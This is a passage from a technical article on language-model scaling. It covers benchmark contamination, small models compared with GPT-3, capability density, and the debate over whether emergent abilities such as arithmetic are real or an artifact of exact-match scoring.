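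On the tests in the comparison with GPT-2, contamination explains almost none of the gain. LAMBADA had many real overlaps, but leaving them out changed GPT-3's score by less than half a point. Overlap also added little to GPT-2's scores. When Radford and colleagues removed LAMBADA items that overlapped with WebText, accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, and they estimated that overlap added at most one point on CoQA. The check looks for matching runs of words, so it cannot find reworded questions and is better at ruling out copied answers than close paraphrases of them.

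### Small models that match GPT-3

If data can replace parameters, a small model trained on enough good text should reach GPT-3's scores. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 6 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as GPT-3, and for other models of similar size. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds a newer 7-billion-parameter model with a different design. The GPT-3 series includes a 6.7-billion-parameter model, so the table also shows how much has changed at about the same size.

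| Test | GPT-3 series, 6.7 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Olmo 3, 7 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | Olmo Hybrid, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 29.7 | 36.5 | 71.5 | 57.2 | 72.9 |
| Natural Questions | 17.0 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 34.8 |
| LAMBADA (GPT-3 models without examples) | 70.3 | 76.2 | 68.9 | 73.0 | 70.2 |
| CoQA | 77.3 | 85.0 | 72.8 | 61.6 | 67.4 |

On DROP, the two Olmo models score about twice as high as GPT-3 with one twenty-fifth of the parameters. Olmo 3 also does much better on MMLU's exam questions, scoring between 59.7% and 75.0% on the four groups of subjects, compared with GPT-3's 43.9% overall. The lead on Natural Questions is small and could disappear if the newer tests gave partial credit, because GPT-3 was scored only on exact matches. On LAMBADA, the two Olmo models do no better than the 2020 GPT-3 model of about the same size, and Qwen3 is less than three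 points ahead of that model.

The low CoQA scores probably reflect the answer format more than reading ability. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scores 12.4 when it writes out the answers and 95.8 when it chooses among options.

Training Olmo 3 took about four fifths as many operations as training GPT-3, by the usual estimate (6 × 7 billion parameters × 6 trillion tokens, or 2.5 × 10²³). Olmo 3 had far fewer parameters but was trained on far more text. The text was also better, and included 100 billion tokens late in training with many mathematics problems, programming tasks and practice questions. Some of the gain on tests such as DROP may therefore come from training on similar exercises, which GPT-3 did not have.

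Developers have taken this trade further with models about the size of GPT-2. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on about 11 trillion tokens. But longer training has not raised every score for models this small. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 1-billion-parameter model gets 73.8% on PIQA, slightly less than GPT-3 XL's 75.1%. The 12-billion-parameter model gets 81.8%, about the same as GPT-3, and the 4-billion-parameter model gets 79.6%, about the same as GPT-3's score on unflagged items.

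Some small models also get their ability from bigger ones. Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger model assigns to each token. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters that the French company Mistral made by cutting down a 24-billion-parameter model. The smaller models kept much of the original's ability. Such models show that a few billion parameters can hold an ability, but not that a model of that size could have learned it from raw text.

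### How fast the required size has fallen

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) tries to measure this trend with capability density, the estimated number of parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to match a given model's benchmark scores, divided by the number that model actually has. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the fit used 29 open models, and the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months.

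This rate cannot hold for long or for every ability. Over three years, it would cut the required size by a factor of almost 2,000, and a model with fewer than 100 million parameters could match GPT-3. The trend is often illustrated with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, but that is a reduction of only a factor of ten. The density estimate also depends on benchmarks that developers try to improve on, partly through their choice of training text. Its creators warn that researchers must keep replacing the tests as models approach the top marks.

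The strongest evidence of a limit comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which argues that better training can pack reasoning into fewer parameters, but not arbitrary facts. For example, nobody can deduce the year an obscure museum opened. Even if a model can narrow it down to the last five centuries, it has to store about 9 bits to identify the exact year, and earlier experiments suggest that a parameter holds only 2 to 4 bits of such knowledge.

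Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in size. Among 100 models with known release dates, scores for models of the same size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The density trend predicted a gain of 1.29 points a month.

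Li's method favours this result somewhat, because Li dropped questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which strengthens the link between score and size. That filter doesn't obviously explain why release date made so little difference, so the contrast with reasoning is still convincing.

On Natural Questions, Olmo 3 scores nearly twice as high as the GPT-3 model of about the same size, which seems to contradict Li. Scoring differences may explain part of the gap, but the main reason is probably that the GPT-3 model saw only 300 billion tokens and never filled its capacity for facts. The questions in the benchmark are also about things that many people search for, which a small model can learn if it trains for long enough, whereas obscure facts still require enough parameters to store them.

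## What it means to call an ability emergent

Knowledge of obscure facts grows steadily with the number of parameters. Other abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, seem to be missing from small models and present in large ones, and researchers often call these abilities emergent. They use the word in at least five senses:

- Small models lack the ability and large ones have it.
- The ability appears suddenly as models grow.
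- Nobody could have predicted it from the results of smaller models.
- The model has the ability although nobody trained it for that task.
- The model's internal organization has changed, so that a new and simpler description explains its behaviour without reference to individual parameters.

An ability can be emergent in one of these senses but not another, so some disagreements about emergence are only about what the word means.

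### From physics to language models

The modern scientific use of the term owes most to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists could therefore predict how a huge number of particles behaves by extrapolating from a few. New properties appear at each level of complexity, and describing them takes new concepts and new research. One of his main examples was broken symmetry. The laws that govern atoms favour no particular position or direction, yet the atoms in a crystal sit in particular places and line up in particular directions. Describing the crystal requires quantities that have no counterpart in a description of a single atom.

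Kaplan and colleagues borrowed Anderson's phrase in January 2020 to warn that a smooth fall in loss might hide qualitative changes in what a model can do, just as smooth economic growth doesn't show which new technologies drive it.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that cannot add has to guess among ten digits, which gives a surprise of 2.3 nats. If it learns to add and its surprise on these tokens falls to 0.1 nats, its average loss over all text falls by about 0.00002 nats, which is too small to notice on a graph of the loss.

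Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for such hidden steps in more than 110 training runs, using models with 290 million to 6 billion parameters. They tracked the loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of held-out text. Typically, the loss on a token stayed high for a while, dropped within a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The drop came at about the same point in runs that differed only in their random seeds. They described each token's loss with the formula

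ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_end + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here t is the point in training, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The drop has size Δ and is centred on τ, and a larger λ makes it more abrupt. Many tokens had an early τ and progressively fewer had a later one, roughly following a power law. When Wang and colleagues added up the drops, they recovered the smooth curve of the total loss. The same decomposition worked when they varied the amount of data or the model size instead of the training time.

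This supports the warning by Kaplan and colleagues, but only for single tokens in models much smaller than GPT-3. An ability such as addition involves many tokens in many contexts. If a model learns to predict these tokens at different times, the ability as a whole still improves gradually.

### The definition from 2022

Most later papers use a definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), under which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Wei and colleagues traced the idea to Anderson through a looser definition, in which quantitative changes lead to qualitative ones.

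"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper adds that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from small models, and that on a graph the scores stay close to guessing up to some size and then rise far above it. It calls this a phase transition, a term with a much stricter meaning in physics. This account combines absence, unpredictability and suddenness, which need not occur together. An ability could be absent below a certain size and then improve slowly and predictably.

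They also listed the scale at which various abilities first appeared. The table gives some of their entries. LaMDA, like PaLM, is a Google model.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognizing toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 series | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
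| Mathematical word problems, with the reasoning written out | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These thresholds vary in Wei and colleagues' own examples, and the researchers did not claim they were fixed. Writing out the steps helped a 40-million-parameter model with eight-digit sums, while GPT-3, which had to give the answer directly, needed over 4,000 times as many parameters to have any success with five-digit sums. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better than guessing, while two larger models, GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, did not. Possible reasons include better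 training data and PaLM's way of splitting numbers into single digits.

WiC, the test of word meanings, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model simply lacks an ability or its design makes that ability impossible. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 failed the test partly because it reads text only from left to right. PaLM does too, but its largest version did clearly better than chance.

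Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects that the definition describes graphs and ignores what happens inside the model. If developers had only built large models, nobody would know that small ones fail, so nobody could call any ability emergent in this sense, even though the large models would be the same. The objection seems right, though it matters less to someone who only wants to know what will change when the next model is larger.

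### Arithmetic

Arithmetic is the standard example of an emergent ability. Brown and colleagues wrote ten tests of 2,000 random problems each, such as "What is 48 plus 76?". For the "two-digit" tests they drew numbers evenly from 0 to 99, so some had only one digit, and they did the same for longer numbers. An answer counted only if it was exactly right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 50 solved problems in the prompt.

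| Test | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion (GPT-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 4.50 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 2.70 | 13.6 | 52.4 | 98.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 0.55 | 0.90 | 8.40 | 80.4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 0.35 | 1.05 | 9.20 | 94.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 25.5 |
| Four-digit subtraction | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 26.8 |
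| Five-digit addition | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 9.30 |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.90 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.85 | 6.10 | 7.05 | 29.2 |
| Three one-digit numbers, such as 6+(4*8) | 5.75 | 7.60 | 9.95 | 21.3 |

The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit sums about half the time and got less than 10% right on everything else. GPT-3 was perfect at two-digit addition and usually right with three digits, but it failed on about nine out of ten five-digit problems. These scores depend on the prompt. With one solved problem in the prompt instead of 50, the 13-billion-parameter model's addition scores rose to 73.0% with two digits and 15.4% with three.

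To check whether GPT-3 had memorized the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the test's three-digit problems, written either with a plus or minus sign or in words. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, less than 1% of each. The search would have missed problems laid out in other ways, such as in columns. But memorization could explain a score of 80% only if the search had missed nearly all the test problems that were in the text.

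GPT-3 often failed to carry a one, as in answering 75 to 47 + 38. People make this kind of mistake when they add digit by digit, but there is no particular reason for faulty recall to produce it. Brown and colleagues did not report how common the mistake was. They also reported no search of the training data for two-digit problems. Only 10,000 of these exist, so memory may have contributed more to GPT-3's perfect score on them.

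Wei and colleagues list three-digit arithmetic as emerging at 13 billion parameters, although the model of that size solved fewer than one in ten of these problems. They credit this number to Brown and colleagues in their list, but the graph they discuss comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from many contributors. The BIG-Bench test mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication and includes only two solved problems in the prompt.

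Even on the original test, one could defend either date, because the definition leaves open whether "present" means detectable or usable. Always answering 999 would solve 0.1% of three-digit additions, so 8.4% is far better than guessing, but it is far too low for anyone to rely on the model.

### Applying the definitions

Arithmetic only roughly fits the description "absent in small models and present in large ones", because the smaller models had a slight ability to do it. The 350-million-parameter model solved 4.1% of two-digit additions, compared with the 1% it would have solved by always answering 99. Whether GPT-2 could translate into French is also a matter of degree.

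Reversing words is not emergent in this sense, because no model in the GPT-3 series could do it. If a larger model of the same kind succeeded, the ability would then count as emergent, even though GPT-3 had not changed, as happened with WiC.

The strongest evidence that arithmetic ability appears suddenly is between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, where accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 11.9% to 55.5% although model size less than doubled. Three-digit addition had a larger jump between 13 and 175 billion parameters, but the GPT-3 series has no models between those sizes to show how sudden it was. Part of the steepness may also come from the scoring, which gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit.

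Translation scores also jump, but the model size at which they do depends on how many examples the prompt contains. In the GPT-3 series, the French-to-English score jumps between 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters with no examples, and between 125 and 350 million with 64. Anyone who tested only without examples would have placed the threshold at a model nearly eight times too large.

GPT-3's arithmetic scores were hard to predict accurately from those of smaller models. The score for three-digit addition rose from 0.55% at 1.3 billion parameters to 0.90% at 6.7 billion. A power law through these two points predicts about 2.4% for GPT-3, which actually scored 80.4%. A power law through the scores at 6.7 and 13 billion is so steep that it passes 100% at around 27 billion. Neither forecast is good, but the second at least shows that a sharp rise was possible. The two-digit scores were another warning,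 because they had already begun to rise steeply.

Later researchers developed better forecasting methods than extending a curve. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes two. In the first, researchers fine-tune small models on a task and use the results to forecast when larger models will manage it without fine-tuning. This works only up to about four times the scale of the models tested, so it would not have worked across the 13-fold gap below GPT-3. The second is a statistical predictor trained on the results of many past models. Emergent abilities were harder to forecast with it than other abilities, but not impossible. Whether an ability is unpredictable therefore depends partly on the forecasting method, and an ability may stop being emergent in this sense when someone finds a better method.

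GPT-2's ability to translate was partly predictable. Radford and colleagues had reason to expect some ability, because web pages contain examples of translation, but they had no way to calculate the score. On the task of reversed words, extrapolation worked, because every smaller model scored close to zero and so did GPT-3.

"Not trained for" is the least useful of the five senses. Nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to do arithmetic or GPT-2 to translate French. But GPT-3's training text contained some sums, and predicting the English half of a bilingual passage is practice in translation. Almost everything a language model can do, including spelling, is emergent if only the training objective matters, but very little is if the content of the text matters. Havlík quotes two conflicting definitions from the literature: a property that the model has without explicit training, and a property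 that it learned from its training data. Neither distinguishes GPT-3 from GPT-2, because both models learned by predicting text.

### A simpler description of the model

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that a new skill is not enough for emergence, however suddenly it appears. They start with examples from physics, such as the flow of water. Predicting it from the molecules would require tracking the position and momentum of every one. Fluid dynamics predicts it well from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, and once these are known, the details of individual molecules add almost nothing. Krakauer and colleagues take Anderson's "different" to refer to such new quantities and the laws that connect them.

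For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that explain what the model does without reference to its billions of parameters. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that a case of emergence should meet at least some of them:

- Adding components produces a new internal organization that has a simple description.
- A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organization.
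- The system forms compressed representations and uses them.
- It finds new basic elements in which to encode regularities.
- What it learned for one task also works for different ones.

Abruptness is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Fluid dynamics is an emergent description of water, but it doesn't require any sudden change in the water. A computer program may fail until a programmer adds the last control loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call its success emergent.

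They also distinguish two routes to complex behaviour, which they call knowledge-out and knowledge-in emergence. In knowledge-out emergence, structure arises from many simple, nearly identical parts, such as molecules. In knowledge-in emergence, it arises in a system that takes in much information from a complex environment, such as a brain or a language model. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters individually to fit an enormous amount of human writing. An impressive skill may therefore be a patchwork of details copied from the text, with no simpler organization behind it. Test scores alone cannot rule this out, so researchers have to look inside the model.

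One promising case is a small transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. But a later study described this representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence that the model relied on it is weak.

GPT-3's carrying mistakes in arithmetic suggest that it uses a general procedure, but they are evidence from its outputs alone. Berti and colleagues describe a study that found more direct evidence in other language models, whose internal representations held partial results, digit by digit, as they worked on a sum. The important change came around the tenth layer, and the method became less reliable with longer numbers.

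The same survey reports a comparison that includes GPT-2. The task was to continue a pattern such as "dog cat dog" or "dog cat cat" with new words. In newer models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, the researchers found a mechanism with three stages:

1. Attention heads in early layers replace the words with abstract variables, so that both "dog cat dog" and "sun tree sun" become ABA.
2. Heads in middle layers continue the pattern of variables.
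3. Heads in later layers turn the predicted variable back into a word.

The researchers could identify the variable from the internal representations with over 98% accuracy, even for words they had not used to build their decoder. All four sizes of GPT-2 lacked robust heads of the kind needed for the first stage, and they did badly on the task. This is some of the best evidence that language models after GPT-2 gained a new internal organization. But the comparison did not include GPT-3, and it cannot show that size was the cause because the newer models also had different training text.

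Reversing words would be a good test of this stricter kind of emergence, because one short rule covers every word. GPT-3 had evidently not learned a usable version of that rule. GPT-2's translation also shows no outward sign of a new organization, since a model could match its score in French with little more than stored pairs of words and phrases.

Havlík also wants a definition based on what happens inside the network, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. On this view, a network's abilities are emergent because nobody can deduce them from the behaviour of its individual neurons. This applies to nearly any trained network, so it would make GPT-2's poor French as emergent as GPT-3's arithmetic, and the word would no longer help to compare them. The standard set by Krakauer and colleagues is more useful because an ability can fail it, but it is much harder to apply. Wei and colleagues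 catalogued 137 emergent abilities, and Berti and colleagues say that most of them remain untested in this way.

### Is it all in-context learning?

Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that so-called emergent abilities are a by-product of in-context learning. They tested models from four families, including GPT-3, on 22 tasks. According to a summary by Berti and colleagues, models that had no examples in the prompt and had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were knowledge of Hindu mythology, which depends on memory, and the grammar of nonsense words.

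Bigoulaeva and colleagues concluded that larger models had become better at using examples in the prompt but had not gained new reasoning abilities. Fine-tuning on instructions had a similar effect, they argued, because it let models use in-context learning implicitly. Since in-context learning improves predictably with size, they saw no reason to call the results emergent.

Havlík replies that one cannot separate a model's abilities from its input in this way. A trained network does nothing until it receives a prompt, and inside the network an example is just more input, like the question itself. This is a fair point about the word "ability", but it doesn't change the experimental finding that a model fails without examples. That finding is still useful, and it fits the evidence that examples often help a model recognize which task to do.

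Berti and colleagues respond that newer models have made the study outdated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, scored 96.4% on a test of school mathematics. Such scores show how much models have improved, but not why, because developers trained these models extensively to follow instructions and to reason. The scores therefore don't show whether GPT-3 needed examples.

GPT-3's arithmetic is a better test. With no solved problems in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model got 1.4% of three-digit additions and 1.35% of three-digit subtractions right, while GPT-3 got 34.2% and 48.3%. Neither model was fine-tuned on instructions, and the search of the training text makes memorization unlikely. With fifty solved problems in the prompt, GPT-3's scores rose to 80.4% and 94.2%. In-context learning therefore accounts for much of GPT-3's arithmetic, but not all of it.

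## Whether the sudden jumps come from the way ability is scored

GPT-3's arithmetic improved abruptly on tests that gave no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that scoring rules like this one create most of the jumps that researchers call emergent, by making gradual improvement look sudden. This explains much of the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic, though probably not all of it. It explains jumps on multiple-choice tests less well.

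### How exact match exaggerates a gradual improvement

The argument has four steps:

1. As models of the same family grow, their loss per token falls smoothly.
2. The probability that they give to the right token therefore rises smoothly.
3. An exact-match score counts an answer only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, a model that gets each token right with probability p gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L.
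4. The score can therefore stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply, although p never jumps.

For an answer of five tokens, the numbers are:

| Accuracy per token | Answers with all five tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The last column is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. This distance falls in proportion to the error rate, so a gradual improvement appears as a gradual change in the score.

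Small tests make the jumps look more sudden. A model with 20% accuracy per token gets 0.03% of five-token answers right, so it would probably score zero on a test of 1,000 questions. If the model family also has few large models, the graph has no points between the low scores and the high ones.

Step 1 is the weakest, because the scaling laws describe the average loss over all text, which can fall smoothly even if the loss on the digits of sums drops suddenly. Step 3 is also an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model that misunderstands the task will tend to get all the tokens wrong together.

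### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first had models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved problems in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size. They then generated many more test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Exact-match accuracy also fell with answer length at roughly the rate that p^L predicts.

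Rescoring the same outputs is a good test because only the score changes. But OpenAI offered only four of these models to outsiders at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. In the 2020 results, two-digit addition improved most abruptly between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and the new test had no 13-billion-parameter model. Four points, with a 26-fold gap in size before the last one, cannot show that a curve is smooth. Berti and colleagues, who reproduce the graphs in their survey, reject the claim that the abilities "evaporate".

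The 2020 scores include the 13-billion-parameter model, and taking a root undoes the multiplication in step 3. This table treats the answers as two and three digits long.

| | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, exact match | 4.5% | 11.9% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Implied accuracy per digit | 21% | 34% | 74% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition, exact match | 0.55% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 80.4% |
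| Implied accuracy per digit | 18% | 21% | 44% | 93% |

Between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the exact-match score for three-digit addition rose ninefold, while the implied accuracy per digit only doubled. Much of the steepness therefore comes from the scoring. But accuracy per digit had gained just three points over the previous fivefold increase in size, so it didn't rise smoothly either. The calculation is rough, partly because about half the answers have an extra digit, and accounting for this would make the rise somewhat gentler. GPT-3's tokenizer also often puts several digits in one token, so an exact match requires fewer correct tokens.

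The second test used BIG-Bench, the source of several of Wei and colleagues' examples. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jumps with an existing formula, the emergence score, which divides the difference between a model family's best and worst results by the typical step from one model size to the next. If five models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 54, the range is 53 and the typical step is 1, so the emergence score is 53. Only 5 of the 39 scoring methods in BIG-Bench showed possible jumps. Berti and colleagues object that the test was very strict because it counted a case only if its emergence score exceeded 100, which would exclude the example above.

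A list of jumps that Wei had compiled by hand, without this cutoff, gave a similar result. More than 92% of them occurred under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model's most probable option is right and 0 otherwise. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those two methods. Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that some jumps could be due to chance, given the number of combinations of task, scoring method and model family. They put that number at about a million, but multiplying their own figures (220 tasks, 40 methods and 10 families) gives 88,000, which could still produce some jumps by chance.

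The jumps disappeared when the LaMDA models' public outputs were scored with the Brier score instead of the multiple-choice grade. The Brier score measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answers.

In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models that normally improve smoothly. Small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by requiring a model to classify every character in a set correctly. These experiments show that the choice of score can create a jump, but not that it caused the jumps reported in language models. The researchers say that language models may have real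 emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

### Jumps on multiple-choice tests

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier and judged it incomplete. One reason was that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where the model picks one option and its score doesn't depend on getting several tokens in a row right. On MMLU, for instance, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

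They also rescored three BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers, using methods that give partial credit, such as BLEU, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that partial credit does not make a score smooth. Standard BLEU is zero if the answer shares no run of four words with the reference, and in their simulations a slight rise in the error rate made the score fall sharply.

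One explanation for sudden jumps on multiple-choice tests is that each answer is graded as either right or wrong. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% goes from wrong to right. This explains a sudden change on a single question, but a test score is an average over many questions. If the questions change from wrong to right at different model sizes, the average rises gradually. The score jumps only if many questions change at about the same size, and right-or-wrong grading does not explain why they would.

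Wei and colleagues' measurements give each side some support. On six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped, the loss on the right answer was already falling among the smaller models, so the flat scores hid some kind of progress. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also bent at the model size where scores jumped. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the small models' loss fell on the wrong options as well as the right ones, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The losses on right and wrong options diverged only at the size where accuracy rose, so most of the hidden progress on these tasks was not an improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones.

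### Whether a smoother score measures the same ability

A smooth score is useful only if it still measures the ability in question. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, show how the Brier score can mislead. For one question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Take a test with four options, each right equally often, and two models that ignore the questions:

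| Probabilities for A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 25% | 1.5 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 0.75 |

A family of models that moved from the first row to the second would show a large, smooth improvement without learning anything about the subject. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as evidence of ability. They applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results, assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks, and the results would be evidence for emergence rather than against it.

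Edit distance has a similar problem. A model that answers 5,217 when the sum is 4,217 has three of the four digits right, but its answer is off by a thousand. A model can also reduce its edit distance just by learning how long the answers should be. Partial credit makes more sense for translation, because a sentence with one wrong word is often still useful. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best way to score a model depends on what people want from it.

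### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues also ran the most thorough experiment on whether the jumps still appear when ability is scored continuously. They plotted ability against pre-training loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting the general text it learns from, instead of against model size. Models of different sizes can reach the same loss, so the plot shows whether size affects ability other than through the loss.

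All the models had nearly the same design and the same tokenizer, and learned from the same mixture of English and Chinese text, in a ratio of four to one. There were two sets:

- Three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers tested them about every 43 billion tokens.
- Twenty-eight smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. Each run had its own learning-rate schedule, which avoids the problem of measuring runs partway through.

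The 12 benchmarks used to test the models, six in English and six in Chinese, covered factual recall, everyday reasoning, reading comprehension, pronoun reference, exams and mathematical word problems.

On every benchmark, models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss. On eight benchmarks, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. None of the 28 smaller models got clearly past guessing on them.

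Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved at losses above the threshold, but only towards the 0.75 that a model gets by giving every option the same probability. An unfamiliar answer format is an unlikely explanation, since RACE has a similar format and improved from the start. They think the four benchmarks with a threshold are harder.

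They propose to call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. In their formula, performance above guessing is zero until the loss L falls below a threshold η, and after that it is some function f(L) that increases as the loss falls. If the amount of training text is fixed and the loss follows L = E + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ is a constant, the model reaches the threshold at

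N = N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/α)

parameters. A threshold in loss therefore looks like a threshold in size when all the models train on the same amount of text, as the GPT-3 series did.

This is strong evidence that some abilities are absent above a certain loss, however they are scored. It is weaker evidence for sudden jumps, because scores on the four benchmarks rose gradually after the threshold. The researchers also did not use continuous scores for the word problems, so exact match could still explain the flat stretch there.

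The formula of Kaplan and colleagues predicts a loss of 2.44 nats for GPT-2 and 1.73 for GPT-3, on either side of the 2.2 threshold. This may be a coincidence, because the loss depends on the tokenizer and the text, and Du and colleagues warn against comparing it between models trained on different data.

Evidence since then has mostly supported the view that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reaches this conclusion because researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations.

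### Forecasting scores from smaller models

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say that smoother scores make abilities more predictable, but, as Havlík notes, they do not say that researchers should give up harsh ones. To predict how many sums the next model will get right, a forecaster has to predict the smooth score and then convert it back to the harsh one, which magnifies any error. Suppose answers have 20 tokens and the forecaster expects 95% accuracy per token, but the larger model reaches 97%. By the p^L formula, the forecaster would expect 36% of answers to be right, but 54% would be.

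The conversion is harder still on multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five model families on 12 such benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute. In one set of school science questions, the probability of the right answer followed compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of them. Rescaling the probabilities so that only the listed options counted lowered this share to about 40%, and accuracy followed compute even less closely. Switching to the Brier score did not restore predictability, although it had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper.

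Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. If a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 40% and the others 20% each, it answers correctly. If it gives the remaining 60% to a single wrong option instead, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore also has to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question, and these probabilities vary enormously even when the right option's probability is the same.

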